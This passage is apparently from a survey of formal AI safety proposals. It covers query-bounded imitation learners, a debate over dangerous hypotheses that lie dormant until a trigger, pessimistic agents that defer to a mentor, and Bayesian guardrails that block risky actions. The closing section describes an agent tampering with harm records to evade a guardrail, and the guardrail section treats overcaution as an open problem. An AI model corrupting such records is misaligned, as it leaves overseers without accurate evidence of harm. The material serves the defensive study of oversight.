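The guarantee depends on w, the prior weight of the true model. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays among the leading ones for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is 0.01 and α is 0.0001, that is 99%. They also prove that the agent asks less and less often. If A is the number of actions, the cubes of its query probabilities, added up over its whole life, have an expected total of at most

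A × (24/w + 12) ÷ α³.

The agent may never stop asking altogether, but the probability of a query tends to zero.

The main theorem is that events that would be unlikely if the demonstrator always acted remain unlikely when the agent acts. It assumes that the world responds the same way whoever chose the action, and it covers the case where the true model stays among the leading ones. Unlike earlier work, it needs no upper limit on how bad an event can be.

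The constants are too large for practical use. With two actions and the values above, the limit on queries is about 5 × 10¹⁵. Over 1,000 steps, the main theorem gives a bound below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about 10^(−7,000,000). Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on w a weakness and don't know whether a better proof could improve that dependence.

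The agent did far better than this in a small simulation. The demonstrator worked for a travel agency with three clients and chose four features for each restaurant recommendation, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the probability of a "yes" was 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gave about half a million possible models. A client quit if the recommendations clearly came from the wrong probabilities. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the agent asked an average of 487 times and no client quit. About three-eighths of the steps involved a request, so the agent asked on roughly 4% of requests. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit for this case is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

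In this simulation, the true demonstrator was one of the models, as the theorems require. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, since a computer model of a person will always be somewhat wrong. They also have no general method for estimating w, which a designer needs to set α.

### How many questions the agent has to ask

Cohen presented this work in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, and in the discussion there Christiano asked how the number of queries depends on the true model's prior weight. He described a hard case with N equally likely hypotheses, one of them true, and N decisions. On one decision, which the agent can't identify in advance, all the false hypotheses imply that the same catastrophic action is best. On each of the others, only one false hypothesis predicts that the correct action would be catastrophic.

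At every decision, the agent finds that one hypothesis disagrees with all the others. It can't tell whether that hypothesis is right, so it has to ask every time, and most answers eliminate only one hypothesis. The number of queries therefore grows as 1/w. Christiano thought that w for a realistic model of a person was probably below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴, which would make the number of queries impossibly large.

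Cohen agreed about the worst case and said the bound he had proved was even worse. But he thought most false models would fail quickly. For example, at least half of those with more prior weight than the truth would fail to predict a given paragraph of text, so each early observation would remove a large share of them. The slow phase would begin only when the remaining false models were timed hypotheses. Christiano replied that a useful theorem would have to cover that phase, since these models were the reason for the project.

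#### Kosoy's algorithm

Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, proposed an algorithm that needs far fewer queries. Her sketch covers two actions, 0 and 1, and hypotheses that each predict one of them with certainty. It assumes that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ and that the dangerous hypotheses have a combined prior weight of at most ε. The agent starts by discarding every hypothesis with a weight below δ.

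At each step, let p₀ be the total prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, and p₁ the total for those that predict 1. The agent then follows this rule:

- if p₀ is greater than p₁ + ε, or no survivor predicts 1, it outputs 0;
- if p₁ is greater than p₀ + ε, or no survivor predicts 0, it outputs 1;
- otherwise it asks, and eliminates every hypothesis that predicted the wrong answer.

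The dangerous hypotheses can't determine the output. The leading side is ahead by more than ε, and removing these hypotheses takes at most ε from it, so it would still win.

The agent asks only when the two sides are almost level or when little weight remains. At first, each answer eliminates about half of the remaining weight, so it takes about log(1/ε) queries to reduce that weight to around ε. After that, each query eliminates at least one hypothesis. Each has a weight of at least δ, so there can be only about ε/δ more queries. The total is roughly

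log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this is about 7 + 10 = 17 queries, compared with 1,000 if the number grew as 1/δ. The number is smaller because of the assumption that dangerous hypotheses have little total weight. In Christiano's hard case they have nearly all the weight, so ε/δ is close to N and the agent still needs about N queries.

#### What remained in dispute

Christiano accepted that this settled the number of queries for Bayesian predictors imitating a deterministic human. For a human who acts partly at random, he expected on the order of (ε/δ)² queries, because a dangerous hypothesis could shift the probabilities slightly instead of making a clear error. Cohen was less sure that the result would extend so easily, because probabilities of error can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum.

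Christiano's main doubt was about the size of ε/δ. He thought there was a significant probability that it was 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would mean over 10³⁰ queries. Cohen pointed out that one query is enough to stop a single dangerous hypothesis, however much weight it has, so the number of dangerous hypotheses is what matters. Christiano answered that if a dangerous program is 100 bits shorter than the true one, adding meaningless bits to it yields about 2¹⁰⁰ other dangerous programs that are still shorter than the true one. Cohen accepted this. Kosoy thought that most flaws in a prior would affect true and dangerous hypotheses alike, and suggested priors that might keep the ratio low. Christiano feared that any remaining gap could be exploited.

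He also worried that running enough hypotheses to detect disagreement, instead of just one, could multiply a system's computing needs by ε/δ, and that asking people could be unsafe if many systems stopped to wait for them at the same moment. Kosoy hoped that efficient systems could consider several plausible hypotheses at once, and that an early AI project could work out how to organise the others.

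Her sketch also assumes that any predictor built only from harmless hypotheses is safe, and the two valves are a counterexample.

### Pessimism with a mentor

An imitator aims to do what its demonstrator does, so it has no reason to do better. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can do better. Its hypotheses are models of the world, and it collects the most probable ones until their total posterior probability exceeds β. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case performance across those models, and sometimes lets a mentor act instead.

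The agent does draw hypotheses to decide when to defer. At each step it samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn if both were true. It defers if this reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random positive amount, or if its worst-case reward is zero. A bad draw can therefore make it defer unnecessarily, but can't make it act on the sampled hypothesis.

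This handles both versions of the wolves example, as long as the mentor knows the forest. Suppose wolves have a weight of 0.3 and β is 0.95. The agent has to consider both hypotheses, so the path's worst case is 0 and the agent takes the road, which earns 0.8. Suppose the agent also thinks the mentor is equally likely to always take the path or always take the road. With probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, it draws "no wolves" and "takes the path", in which case the mentor would earn 1, or 0.2 more than the agent. If the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, it is below 0.2 one time in ten, so the agent defers on 3.5% of days. If the mentor then takes the path safely, the agent drops the wolves hypothesis and starts using the path. If the mentor takes the road, the agent learns that the mentor would earn no more than it does, and stops asking.

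#### Why the agent avoids unprecedented events

Suppose the agent's list includes the true model of the world and an otherwise identical copy in which all rewards are zero after some event E. As with a timed hypothesis, no evidence counts against the copy until E happens. If β is high enough, the copy stays in the set of models the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst case of zero later reward, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor.

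Designers don't have to describe E, or even think of it, as long as the list is rich enough to include a copy for it. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model within certain limits on computing time and memory. They prove that the agent never causes E for the first time with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) ÷ (c × w),

where w is the prior weight of the true model and c × w is that of the copy. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.9999999.

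The agent acts as if it had a wolves hypothesis for every event that has never happened. It therefore avoids harmless and beneficial new events as well as disasters, unless the mentor introduces them.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability that it defers to the mentor tends to zero. The agent can earn more than the mentor by using familiar actions differently. If a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

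These performance results give no rate, and for worlds this general, traps rule out any regret bound. The agent is also computationally intractable unless its list of models is very simple. Because it recalculates the worst case of future rewards at every step, it can abandon a plan halfway without having learned anything, as the agent at the toll road did.

### Limits on the probability of harm

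In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) separate caution from the choice of actions. An agent of any kind proposes an action, and a *guardrail* blocks it if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a set limit. But the true probability of harm depends on which hypothesis is true.

Bengio and colleagues propose two cautious estimates of the probability of harm. The first uses the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. If observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability once the agent has enough data. The second uses the highest harm predicted by any leading hypothesis (defined by α as before), and its guarantee doesn't require independent observations. If α is less than δ × w, where δ is now the acceptable chance of failure and w is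 the prior weight of the truth, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate never falls below the true probability.

Suppose three hypotheses have weights 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, and predict harm from an action with probabilities 1%, 10% and 90%.

| Estimate | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | 7.7% |
| Highest among leading hypotheses, α = 0.1 | 10% |
| Highest among leading hypotheses, α = 0.01 | 90% |
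| Hypothesis with the highest weight × harm | 90% |

With a limit of 15%, the average and the estimate with α = 0.1 would allow the action, and the other two would block it.

#### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on an agent in a bandit problem with ten actions. The rewards depended on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, which gave 1,024 equally likely hypotheses. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so pursuing reward conflicted with safety. Each episode lasted up to 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail and limit.

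With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the posterior average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions, and sometimes the reverse. A guardrail that used the estimate based on weight times harm was about as restrictive as one with a low α.

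The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the cautious estimates to a simple average in this task. The theorem is also demanding, since with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses it gives no guarantee unless α is below 1/1,024, and the guardrail blocked nearly everything when α was very low. At high values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the harm from actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

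A guardrail given the true hypothesis still allowed many explosions when the limit was a 10% risk of explosion per action, because 25 actions at that limit have a 93% chance of causing at least one. A designer has to set the limit according to how many actions the agent will take, just as with the weight of a dangerous hypothesis.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among the open problems and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless actions might reduce it. They also consider an agent that could tamper with the records of harm. The hypothesis that predicts harm and the one that predicts only *recorded* harm fit the data equally well until the records fail, after which the data favour the second, which is the wrong one for safety. With a low enough α, both remain among the leading hypotheses until that failure, so if the hypothesis that predicts harm counts tampering as harm, the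 guardrail can block the attempt before it corrupts the evidence.
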